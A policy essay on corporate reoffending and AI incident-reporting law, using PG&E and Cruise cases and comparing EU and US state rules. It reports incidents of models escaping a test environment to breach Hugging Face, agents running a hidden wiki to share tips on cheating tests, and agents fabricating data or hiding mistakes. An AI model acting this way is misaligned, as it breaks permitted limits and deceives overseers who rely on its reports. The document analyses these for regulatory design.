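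Kluin and colleagues take the possibility of defiance seriously but cite little direct evidence for it in corporate records. A list of violations doesn't show why a firm committed them. A firm might commit more violations after a regulator tightens the rules because there are more rules to break. To test for defiance, researchers would have to question managers before and after enforcement and compare their answers with what their firms did next.

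There is also evidence that strict rules often work. In an international study of business and the environment by Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, described in *Building Better Compliance*, the largest improvements were cuts of 80 to 90 percent in certain discharges. Companies made these cuts in response to regulation, not pressure from local communities or campaigners. Some of them may well have resented the rules that led them to do so. Defiance is therefore likely to explain, at most, the conduct of some firms under some regulators.

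### Firms with a record attract more attention

A second violation may reflect closer scrutiny, whereas all the explanations so far assume that it reflects something about the firm. Follow-up inspections inflate violation counts, and once a firm has settled, officials also know its business and its former employees know whom to contact about violations.

Lund and Sarin tested whether monitors and audits were turning up the later offences. If they were, repeat offenders should have had more of them after their first case, but 27.5 percent had a monitor or regular audits, compared with 27.2 percent of one-time offenders. This makes it less likely that monitoring explains the repeat cases, but journalists, whistleblowers and prosecutors may still have been paying closer attention. Kluin and colleagues accounted for the number of inspections in their Dutch study of chemical firms and still found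 groups with very different records, so attention probably isn't the whole explanation.

Attention can also bring old offences to light. HSBC, the British bank, admitted in 2012 that it had helped launder money for drug cartels, and paid $1.9 billion. It made two more deals with American prosecutors, in 2018 over fraud in currency trading and in 2019 over helping Americans evade tax. The 2012 settlement could not have deterred either offence, because the currency fraud dated from 2010 and 2011 and the tax scheme had ended by 2010. *Corporate Crime and Punishment* nevertheless treats the later deals as a sign that the first settlement did not deter the bank. The same problem arises with Airbus, the prominent example that De Vita and Vozza use. The aircraft maker settled bribery cases in three countries in 2020 and another in France in 2022, but the 2022 case concerned conduct before 2012.

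These cases are therefore repeat settlements but not repeat offences. A researcher who wants to rule out the effect of attention should check the dates and prefer harms that come to light whether or not anyone is watching the firm, such as large fires.

### PG&E, from San Bruno to Paradise

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity to much of California. In September 2010 one of its gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The blast killed eight people, injured 58 and destroyed 38 homes (Dalton, *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate*, 2022). In 2015 the state's utility regulator imposed a $1.6 billion penalty on the company (Control Global, *PG&E is now a convicted felon with court-ordered oversite*, 2017).

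The criminal case ended in a conviction at trial, but the sentence resembled a settlement. In August 2016 a federal jury found PG&E guilty of five wilful violations of pipeline safety law and one count of obstructing the investigation. *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, sets out the January 2017 sentence. PG&E had to pay the legal maximum of $3 million, build a new compliance programme under a monitor, and spend five years on probation. It also had to advertise its crimes in newspapers and on television, and its staff had to do 10,000 hours of community service. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that prosecutors had originally sought $562 million.

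The US District Court for the Northern District of California told PG&E's monitor to prevent further crimes in gas transmission, but the next disaster came from the company's electricity business. On 8 November 2018 a worn hook broke on a nearly century-old transmission tower, and the resulting fire killed 85 people and destroyed more than 18,000 buildings, mostly in the town of Paradise. In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. KPBS's *Profits Over Safety* (2020) puts the fine at $3.5 million, again the maximum, plus $500,000 for the cost of the investigation.

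PG&E's losses went beyond its fines, which on their own look smaller than what it gained by offending. The company also faced the state's $1.6 billion penalty and, later, an estimated $30 billion in wildfire liabilities, which drove it into bankruptcy. In 2007 one of its engineers had asked for $800,000 to replace part of the line that later started the fire. If a disaster there would cost the company $10 billion, the repair was worth making as long as it lowered the chance of that disaster by at least one in 12,500. Managers set aside $200,000 and cancelled the work in 2009. A company that calculated the expected cost correctly would almost certainly have paid for the repair. Either nobody made the calculation, or the people who controlled the budget expected someone else to bear the loss.

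Pressure to perform fits PG&E better than poor finances do. A grand jury found that the company had put profits ahead of safety and had routinely moved repair money into its capital budget so that customers would pay instead of shareholders. William Alsup, the judge who supervised PG&E's probation, said at a hearing that it had "pumped out $4.5 billion in dividends and let the tree budget wither" (KQED, *Judge*). A company that pays out billions is not short of cash. However, Lund and Sarin mention that regulators had refused for nearly a decade to let PG&E raise prices to cover its rising costs.

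There is strong evidence that some firms reoffend because they have weak control over their operations. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022), Judge Alsup attributed PG&E's weak control to its use of contractors to find and remove dangerous trees. PG&E saved on wages and could blame the contractors after a fire, but it sometimes had to beg them for the records. He came to think that PG&E should be split into at least two companies, because smaller utilities would be easier to train.

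Part of PG&E's compliance system also existed only on paper. The company had inspections, but inexperienced staff rushed them. In 2012 a tower on the same line collapsed and pulled down four others, and the company still ignored an engineer's advice to inspect the rest. State investigators found that PG&E had long failed to inspect the tower closely (KQED, 2019). The new programme that the court ordered in 2017 can't explain much of this failure, because it concerned gas.

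Prosecutors considered charging individuals over the 2018 fire but decided they lacked the evidence. This is consistent with the view that firms reoffend because managers escape punishment, but nobody knows whether the threat of prosecution would have changed the decision about the $800,000.

PG&E's reoffending had more to do with customer pressure and lenient regulators than with defiance. The company fought Judge Alsup's proposal that it cut power to risky lines before windstorms, then adopted a similar policy voluntarily. In 2019, the policy's first year, its local distribution lines started no fires in severe winds. After customers complained about blackouts, PG&E relaxed its criteria for cutting power, and in 2020 a tree fell on a live line and started a fire that killed four people. For decades, regulators had also let the company postpone its tree-cutting.

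Closer attention explains even less, because people in California would have noticed the fires whatever PG&E's record. Alsup counted at least 31 wildfires and 113 deaths from the company's equipment during the five years of probation. Officials may even have missed a case, since KQED reported that PG&E might have avoided a probation violation by striking a deal with Butte County over an earlier fire.

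PG&E disputed parts of this account. It blamed drought, climate change and bark beetles for the fires, and said it had spent more than $1 billion trimming 1.3 million trees. Alsup accepted that those conditions made the fires worse but thought they were a reason for PG&E to do more. The case supports pressure to perform, weak control and inspections that were mostly for show as explanations for reoffending, but we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

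### What can be shown at AI firms

For AI firms, the best documented of these causes is pressure from competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests and restricts dangerous models. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This provision does not show that OpenAI has broken a law, or that it would.

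There is also some evidence about release pressure. The *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported in the same month that OpenAI had given some testers days to assess new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, so the shorter period doesn't by itself prove that the tests got worse.

OpenAI was also losing billions of dollars a year at that point. But Google, which has a very profitable advertising business, was releasing models just as quickly, so the wish to keep up with rivals may be enough to explain the hurry.

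There is less evidence on safety staffing. News outlets report resignations and the closure of safety teams, but developers seldom publish how many of their employees work on safety or how that number has changed relative to the rest of the company. Even a good headcount would omit the most important fact, whether those employees can delay a release.

Cruise provides the best evidence of internal failings. After the 2023 crash, it asked the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Its findings document weak control, and a hostility that resembles defiance, at a company that both developed and deployed AI. But they concern a first violation, so they can't show why firms reoffend.

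Most of the argument about deployers is inference. A hospital that buys a triage model may rely on the developer to test it, while the developer relies on the hospital to supervise its use. Each could then blame the other after an injury, much as PG&E blamed its contractors. There is a similar risk when a developer settles a case about one model and a separate team builds the next. The consent order might cover only the first model, just as PG&E's sentence covered gas but not electricity.

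A regulator will need to know the cause before it chooses a remedy, because a measure that addresses one may do nothing about another.

| Cause | Evidence at AI firms | Remedy it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty smaller than the gain | Inferred; the gains from violations are unknown | A larger penalty, a better chance of detection, or confiscation of the gain |
| Pressure to perform | Competitive pressure documented at OpenAI; any link to violations inferred | Minimum testing that binds every developer, so that none can gain by skipping it |
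| Weak control from the centre | Documented at Cruise; inferred elsewhere | Terms that cover the whole group, its contractors and its future models |
| Paper compliance programme | Inferred | Checks on real release decisions, and power for safety staff to stop a release |
| Managers do not pay | Inferred from other industries | Personal penalties, or the loss of bonuses |
| Defiance | Hostility to regulators documented at Cruise; its effect inferred | Clear reasons and a fair hearing, without dropping the duty |
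| Closer attention | Inferred | Comparison of violations per inspection, and of the dates of the misconduct |

The refused request for $800,000 is some of the most revealing evidence in the PG&E case because it shows what the company knew and how much it chose to save. After a violation, an AI regulator could look for similar evidence by asking which requests for more testing time, staff or computing power managers had refused in the previous two years, and why. If many refusals came just before a rival's launch, competitive pressure would be the likely cause. If nobody had asked for anything, the regulator should find out whether the safety staff knew about the problem and whether they thought asking would make a difference.

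## Deciding what must be reported, by whom and when

A regulator can't ask why managers refused extra testing until it knows that something went wrong. With AI, it will often have to learn this from the firm, because the firm holds the logs. The reporting rules therefore largely determine which incidents the regulator learns about.

Five sets of rules matter most. Two are in the EU AI Act. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or emergency patients, and Article 55(1)(c) covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. The other three, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, are state laws for frontier developers, the firms that train the largest models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that the states have enacted all three.

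| Rule | Start | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 | Developer of a high-risk system to a national authority or the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions |
| EU, Article 55(1)(c) | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Developer of a model with systemic risk to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
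| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Frontier developer to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026 but did not name Article 73. In the law firm Osborne Clarke's (2026) marked-up text of the amended Act, Article 73 falls under the general start date of 2 August 2026, but the provisions that make a system high-risk start later. They apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's own list, which includes hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as toys and lifts that other EU safety laws already cover. Until then, a developer can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

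Older systems may be exempt for longer. The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using a triage model from 2026 for years without its developer having to report anything under Article 73.

Congress may override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would also override state AI laws. That bill would give AI firms a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. Neither draft affects the state duties unless Congress passes it.

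### The trigger

Under the EU Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The EU's code of practice, which developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds serious cybersecurity breaches to this list.

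The three state laws define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. It can be any of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The laws set the bar at over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or damage above $1 billion.
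- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how these definitions work in practice. In May and June, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it as a message board. In July, during an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

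| | Hugging Face breach | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Who found it | Security teams at both companies | A wiki moderator noticed the edits in June; outside researchers later traced them to OpenAI |
| When the public learned | Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible | The researchers and Reuters published on 4 September; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
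| Report to the AI Office | Yes | Yes, on a date the Commission won't give |

Accounts of the July discovery differ. In *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, Wheatley (2026) writes that OpenAI knew nothing until Hugging Face told it several weeks afterwards. OpenAI (2026) states that its own security team discovered the activity, and that Hugging Face had already begun containing the breach when the two teams got in touch. OpenAI is the more direct source, but it is describing its own conduct.

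Three of the four state triggers plainly did not apply to the breach, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the fourth applied. The models may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every available means to finish the task. The requirement that the behavior occur outside a test designed to elicit it is arguably met, because the test measured hacking ability and wasn't designed to elicit an attack on a real company. A materially higher catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to show, since the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

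The wiki is an even weaker case than the breach under the fourth trigger. The agents exchanged tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests, which looks like deception, but a wiki is further from a catastrophe than a breach is. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events.

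EU law handles the two incidents differently. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, considers the Hugging Face breach reportable and notes that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. OpenAI also filed a report on the wiki incident, although The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) explains that it fits no obvious category because it caused no security breach at a third party and no measurable harm.

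OpenAI argued that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. On 16 September it published a voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of troubling behaviour from the previous six months. In some, agents had made up data or hidden their mistakes. The reports are useful, but a company that writes its own standard can narrow it after a bad year.

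A better legal trigger would not depend on harm. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected events and security failures. This is the right aim, but "unexpected" is a poor basis for a penalty because a firm can always say that it expected the event. A legislator could instead base the duty to report on facts that an inspector can check. For example, a developer might have to report whenever its system enters or alters someone else's computer system without permission, gets past a restriction on its access, or behaves badly enough that the firm withdraws it. The first of these conditions would cover the breach and very probably the wiki.

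### Near misses

None of the five rules requires a firm to report near misses as such. The fourth state trigger comes closest, since it can apply before anyone suffers harm. Under the EU code, a developer reporting a serious incident should include related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses, but by then the incident has already happened.

In the hospital example from the first section, a nurse overruled the triage model a week before it injured a patient. A report that week might have led the developer to withdraw the update. But if a thousand hospitals reported every odd ranking, the regulator couldn't read them all, and the important report could sit in a queue until after the injury.

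To keep the volume manageable, a developer could log all near misses, send the regulator quarterly totals grouped by cause, and report individually only those that could easily have killed someone or that involved a failed safeguard. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports for many events, and would let companies combine and anonymise them so that nobody suffers for finding a problem early.

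### Models in internal use

A developer usually has unreleased models, which its staff may use with fewer safeguards. The model mainly responsible for the July breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

The state laws cover such models. SB 53 requires a report to state whether the incident involved internal use, and requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In the EU, the Article 55 duties begin once a developer places a model on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes. The Hugging Face breach also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, which strengthens the argument that OpenAI had to report it. If the breach had involved only the prototype, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report it.

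The duty to report should apply to any model above a set level of computing power or capability from the moment a firm starts to test or use it, rather than from its release. Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion whether or not customers could buy the model.

A firm that runs more dangerous tests will have more to report, which could discourage testing. Similarly, Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have a reason to do them badly or not at all. The remedy is to require a minimum amount of testing from every frontier developer, so that a firm can't shorten its record by testing less thoroughly.

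### Who reports

All five rules require the developer to report. Only the EU's high-risk rules also require deployers to report. Under those rules, a hospital that uses an AI system and identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the developer and then the authorities. Under the state laws, the hospital has no duty to report, even though its nurses would see the harm first.

In the EU, who receives a report depends partly on whether the system's developer also built the underlying model. Under the 2026 amendments, a developer that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the AI Office, which passes the information to the national authority. A firm that builds the same product on another developer's model reports to the national authority. Two reports of the same fault could therefore go to different offices, and staff would need to compare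 them to notice that both systems use the same model.

Requiring only one firm to report is simpler, but the regulator then depends on that firm to notice incidents. Outside researchers brought the wiki's edits to public notice, and The Next Web concludes that no official monitoring had caught them. Reporting regimes should therefore also accept reports from victims, deployers and researchers. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but few of them will be able to tell whether an event meets the definition.

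### The deadline

Reporting deadlines run from different starting points, so a shorter deadline may not be stricter. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that one occurred. If a developer discovers something odd on 1 March and takes until 21 March to conclude that it was a critical safety incident, its California report is due on 16 March and its New York report on 24 March.

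Article 55 sets no fixed number of days for reporting, although Nolan attributes limits of 15 and two days to it. Those limits come from the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed. Under the code, a developer has two days from becoming aware of an incident to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

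The date of awareness matters a great deal in the wiki case. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), someone on OpenAI's network browsed the wiki on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. If that person was an employee who understood what they saw, a 15-day reporting period would have ended on 6 July, 60 days before the public found out. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before the story came out, but OpenAI has not said when they learned of it.

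In the first days after an incident, the engineers who can explain it are usually also the ones trying to stop it, so a very short reporting deadline can divert them and will probably produce a report with mistakes. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, gave Cruise one day to report its crash, but since June 2025 it has given firms five.

Firms should probably send a brief notice within two or three days and a full report within a month. Arnold and Llerena suggest something similar for cases where a detailed report would interfere with the repair. The deadlines should run from the time any employee has good reason to suspect a reportable event. If they run only from the time senior management reaches a conclusion, the firm can gain time by putting off that decision.

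### The content

A California report has to include only the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use, so a developer could comply in half a page. The Commission expects more. After it received OpenAI's wiki report, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that such reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the planned measures.

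Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI's first account of the July breach left open, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long detection took, and whether OpenAI had seen similar events before. The last question turned out to be important because the wiki activity came before the breach. An official who had read about that activity in June could have asked how OpenAI was containing its agents, though nobody can know whether that would have prevented the breach.

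From these questions and the Cruise case, one can draw up a reasonable minimum:

- The whole sequence of events, including everything that made the harm worse. Cruise's written reports would have failed here.
- The model and version, whether the firm had released it, and which safeguards were switched off.
- How the firm found out, when it did, and when it told the people affected.
- Similar events in the previous two years, including near misses.
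- The amount of use, so that the regulator can calculate a rate.
- What the firm will change, and by what date.

### Protection for the reporter

Employees need protection because they may be the only people outside management who know about an incident. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the wiki, while the company denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. SB 53 forbids retaliation, but it mainly protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to certain officials or managers. It would not protect an engineer who told a journalist about the wiki, for several reasons. The EU's general whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act more broadly, but it helps less if nobody had to report the event.

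The firm's position is less clear, because none of the five rules exempts a developer from penalties for what its incident report reveals. AI legislators could copy a limited safeguard from NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, under which the mere act of notifying an incident must not increase a firm's liability. The firm could still face a penalty for the conduct it disclosed, such as failing to run a required test.

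### Why reports may dry up, or change nothing

According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 gives the reporting duty several purposes, including early warning for authorities and accountability for developers. These two purposes conflict. The prospect of a fine deters firms from reporting, as Wei and Heim pointed out. But if reports never have consequences, firms have little reason to write them well or to fix the faults.

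A firm that cares only about money will report an incident when:

cost of reporting < chance that someone else reveals it × cost if they do

Suppose a fault has injured someone. Reporting it costs the developer $1 million in staff time and lost business, and fixing it costs $3 million. If the developer stays quiet, the regulator has a 20 percent chance of finding out. The table compares the developer's expected costs under three regimes. In the first and third, a developer caught by the regulator also has to pay for the repair. The table excludes lawsuits and damage to the developer's reputation.

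| Regime | Report and fix | Conceal |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million penalty for every incident, reported or not | $14 million | $2.6 million |
| No penalties at all | $4 million | $0 |
| $30 million for concealment, nothing for an incident that the firm reports and fixes | $4 million | $6.6 million |

Only the third regime makes reporting an incident cheaper than concealing it, and only if the regulator has at least about a 12 percent chance of finding out. The wiki incident took place on a public website with an edit history, so outsiders could piece it together. If the agents had used one of OpenAI's own servers, the chance of discovery might have been close to zero without an audit or a whistleblower.

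#### Environmental self-disclosure

The closest real test of the third regime is the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s Audit Policy. A company that finds its own violation, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid most or all of the punitive part of the fine, though the EPA can still take back whatever the company gained from the violation. The policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm and repeat violations, which generally means the same or a closely related violation at the same facility within three years.

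The business scholar Michael Toffel and the legal scholar Jodi Short studied how companies used it. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), they found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them, and if they received immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Leniency and pressure therefore seem to work together. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they compared facilities that disclosed violations with similar ones that didn't. Regulators later inspected the disclosers less, and the disclosers' compliance and environmental performance improved.

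Companies chose whether to disclose, so the improvement may partly reflect managers who had already decided to clean up. The violations they disclosed also tended to be minor. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that disclosed violations were more likely to concern paperwork, and less likely to concern pollution, than those the EPA found itself. If an AI regulator offered leniency for disclosure, companies could likewise report many late forms but very few dangerous models.

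Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) found that facilities with poor compliance histories were significantly less likely to keep their promises to police themselves, while facilities under heavy regulatory surveillance were more likely to keep them. A first-time discloser may therefore deserve some trust, but a firm with a bad record needs inspections as well.

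#### Confidential reporting in aviation

American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before analysing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system but doesn't run it, because pilots had been reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or pilots the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

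The system has collected about two million reports since 1976, so people will report their mistakes when they trust the recipient. The number of accidents this prevented is harder to establish, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period. NASA also warns that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. A pilot who reports a near collision may have been in danger and risks only a licence, whereas a company that reports a fault in its main product may lose customers and investors. The aviation model would suit reports from AI engineers and nurses, or reports of near misses at firms. For serious harm, aviation relies on compulsory reports and an independent investigation.

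#### Crash reports for automated vehicles

NHTSA's rule for automated vehicles is the nearest American precedent for compulsory AI reporting. Since 2021, manufacturers and operators have had to report certain crashes, whether or not their system was at fault. They face penalties for failing to report, not for appearing in the data. Firms have filed thousands of reports, which shows that penalties of this kind don't necessarily discourage reporting.

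Some reports have been late or incomplete. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because many of its reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection.

Cruise provides the clearest example of an incomplete report. It paid $2 million in two federal settlements for omitting that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and another $112,500 to settle with California's utilities commission, which licenses driverless taxi services. The total was small for a company backed by General Motors.

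California's motor vehicle department took much more severe action, suspending Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. But the department cited both the safety of the cars and misrepresentation by the company, so the suspension doesn't show what it would have done about concealment alone.

Cruise's conduct also shows that concealment can be hard to define. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired, found that staff had meant to rely on the video to show officials what happened, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Prosecutors didn't need to settle what every employee had intended, because the written report was false by omission. A form with a direct question about whether the vehicle moved after the collision would have made the omission harder to excuse.

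#### India and stricter regimes

India has considered going further than any of these systems in separating reports from penalties. In January 2025, a government subcommittee recommended that a national AI incident database should not start out as a tool for penalising those who report. The government's AI guidelines, published that November, kept the plan for a national database. Keeping penalties out of the database may encourage small firms and public bodies to take part, but it gives a developer no reason to report a serious fault it wants to hide.

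Since 2022, India's national cybersecurity response agency has required organisations to report many kinds of incident within six hours, including attacks on AI systems, and failure to comply can be a crime. An attack on an AI system in India can therefore be subject to a stricter reporting duty than an injury that the system causes by itself.

China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set even shorter deadlines, of one to four hours for many operators. An operator faces a heavier punishment if its late, false or missing report leads to serious harm, but may receive a lighter one or none if it had taken reasonable precautions and reported properly. There is little public evidence yet on whether this has made Chinese firms more candid.

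### Penalising concealment and failure to correct

The evidence favours a rule that fines developers heavily for hiding an incident and also fines them for failing to fix a known fault in time, but never fines them merely for reporting an incident. This rule gives sensible results in most of the cases discussed so far. Cruise would be fined for its incomplete reports. The triage developer that withdrew its update and reported the injury would not be fined, while the one that left the update running would be.

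This rule is harder to apply to the OpenAI incidents. OpenAI disclosed the July breach to the public and the AI Office, so it would face a penalty only if it failed to repair its test environment. That may seem lenient to Hugging Face, which could still sue. Failing to report the wiki would be a violation only if the law had clearly required a report. A regulator can't fairly punish a firm for concealing something it had no duty to disclose, so a narrow reporting requirement undermines even a well-designed penalty.

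The protection for reporting should cover the incident but not any separate breach of a safety duty. Otherwise, a developer could skip every test the law requires, injure twenty people, report all twenty injuries on time and pay nothing. With this limit, the developer would still pay a penalty for skipping the tests, perhaps a smaller one if it admitted doing so, and would lose whatever it saved. The limit reduces the incentive to report, because the most careless firms would have the most to confess. The EPA accepted the same compromise when it kept the power to recover a company's gains.

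Firms could also avoid finding out about faults. If a developer is penalized only for faults it knew about, its lawyers may prefer that nobody search the logs. The law would have to require firms to keep their logs and do a minimum level of monitoring, so that failing to look is itself a violation. EU law already covers part of this. The AI Office can order firms under its supervision to retain data on their AI systems, and the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models that supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

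"Failure to correct" needs a precise meaning too, because engineers can't always remove a fault from a model completely. A developer might reduce dangerous medical answers by 95 percent and never reach zero. It would be fairer to have the firm propose a measurable target and a deadline in its report, and to let the regulator reject a weak proposal. If the same cause produced another injury after the deadline, the firm would have to show that it had met the target on time.

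No agency can promise protection on behalf of the others. After one crash, Cruise dealt with NHTSA, federal prosecutors and two California agencies. The Next Web reports that after the July breach, 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, and California's attorney general was said to be investigating. If a report that is protected at one agency can become evidence at another, a developer's lawyers will advise it to say as little as possible. The protection should therefore be in the statute and bind every agency that receives the report, with an exception for crimes.

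Firms that have already hidden an incident should lose some of this protection. Both the EPA and the FAA withhold leniency from those with a recent record of violations. An AI regime could do the same for five years after a firm is proven to have hidden an incident. But a high number of reports should not count against a firm, since it may only mean that the firm has many users.

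## Linking incidents to firms and defining a repeat

A regulator can withhold leniency from a firm with a bad record only if it can find that record. The earlier case may be with another agency, filed under a subsidiary the firm has since sold, and may concern a model that has since been renamed. Some of these details are very hard to recover years later, so the regulator should collect them when the first incident is reported.

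### What each entry should contain

| Field | What to enter | What the regulator may miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entity and parent | The company that owed the legal duty, and its ultimate parent on the date of the incident | A repeat by a sister company |
| Model and version | The exact version, and the model it came from | A fault that returns under a new product name |
| Deployer | Who was using the system, and for what | Whether the fault follows the model or stays with one user |
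| Cause | The technical fault, and the decision that let it through | Two different injuries with the same origin |
| Harm | Its type and severity, and the number of people affected | Which repeats matter most |
| Corrective action | What the firm promised to change, and by what date | A broken promise |
| Outcome | Whether there was a violation, of which duty, and when the case ended | Whether a later violation is a repeat at all |

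Regulators could identify companies by the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that financial regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis. The code stays the same when a company changes its name, and the public register has fields for the company's direct and ultimate parents. A young AI company may not have a code if it doesn't trade in financial markets, so an AI regulator would have to require one.

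The cause will usually be the hardest field to fill in. In the hospital example, the technical cause was an update that underrated chest pain in younger women. The underlying decision might have been to release updates without checking the results for women separately. If the developer's next model underrated strokes in women, the same decision would have led to a new technical fault.

Firms also have a reason to leave the cause of an incident vague. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, points out that a company's detailed, honest account of what went wrong is what lawyers suing it would want to find. Regulators should therefore record the firm's explanation separately from the regulator's own findings, and update the entry when an investigation ends.

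### What the public databases record

McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteers and editors. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared it with a similar collection, AIAAIC, using data from May 2024. They also submitted an incident to each to see how the process worked. The AI Incident Database had 657 incidents and AIAAIC had 905. They shared only six fields: identifier, title, description, date, developer and deployer. The AI Incident Database also named the people or groups harmed, while AIAAIC had fields for the system's name, its purpose, the country and the industry.

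Neither had a field for the parent company, the model's version, the promised correction or the outcome of a legal case. The causes may appear in the description or a linked news story, but a researcher would have to read each entry to find them.

Company names also make it harder to link incidents to firms. The most frequent deployers in the AI Incident Database included "facebook", with 36 incidents, and "cruise", with 12. Another 23 were listed under "unknown". Facebook's parent company has called itself Meta since 2021, and General Motors owned most of Cruise, so anyone checking either parent's record would have to know which other names to search for.

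The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to find news reports about AI incidents and group those that seem to concern the same event. Its coverage therefore depends on journalists, as does much of the AI Incident Database's. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports that the number of incidents in the OECD's data rose by almost 50 percent between April and October 2025. More press coverage could have caused some of that increase.

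The OECD has also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria on matters such as the harm, the economic setting and the AI model. It is more detailed than either database, and McGregor credits it with starting work on incident standards at two international bodies. But it is designed to describe events, not to follow legal cases, so a regulator that adopted it would still need to add the chain of ownership, the legal duty and the outcome.

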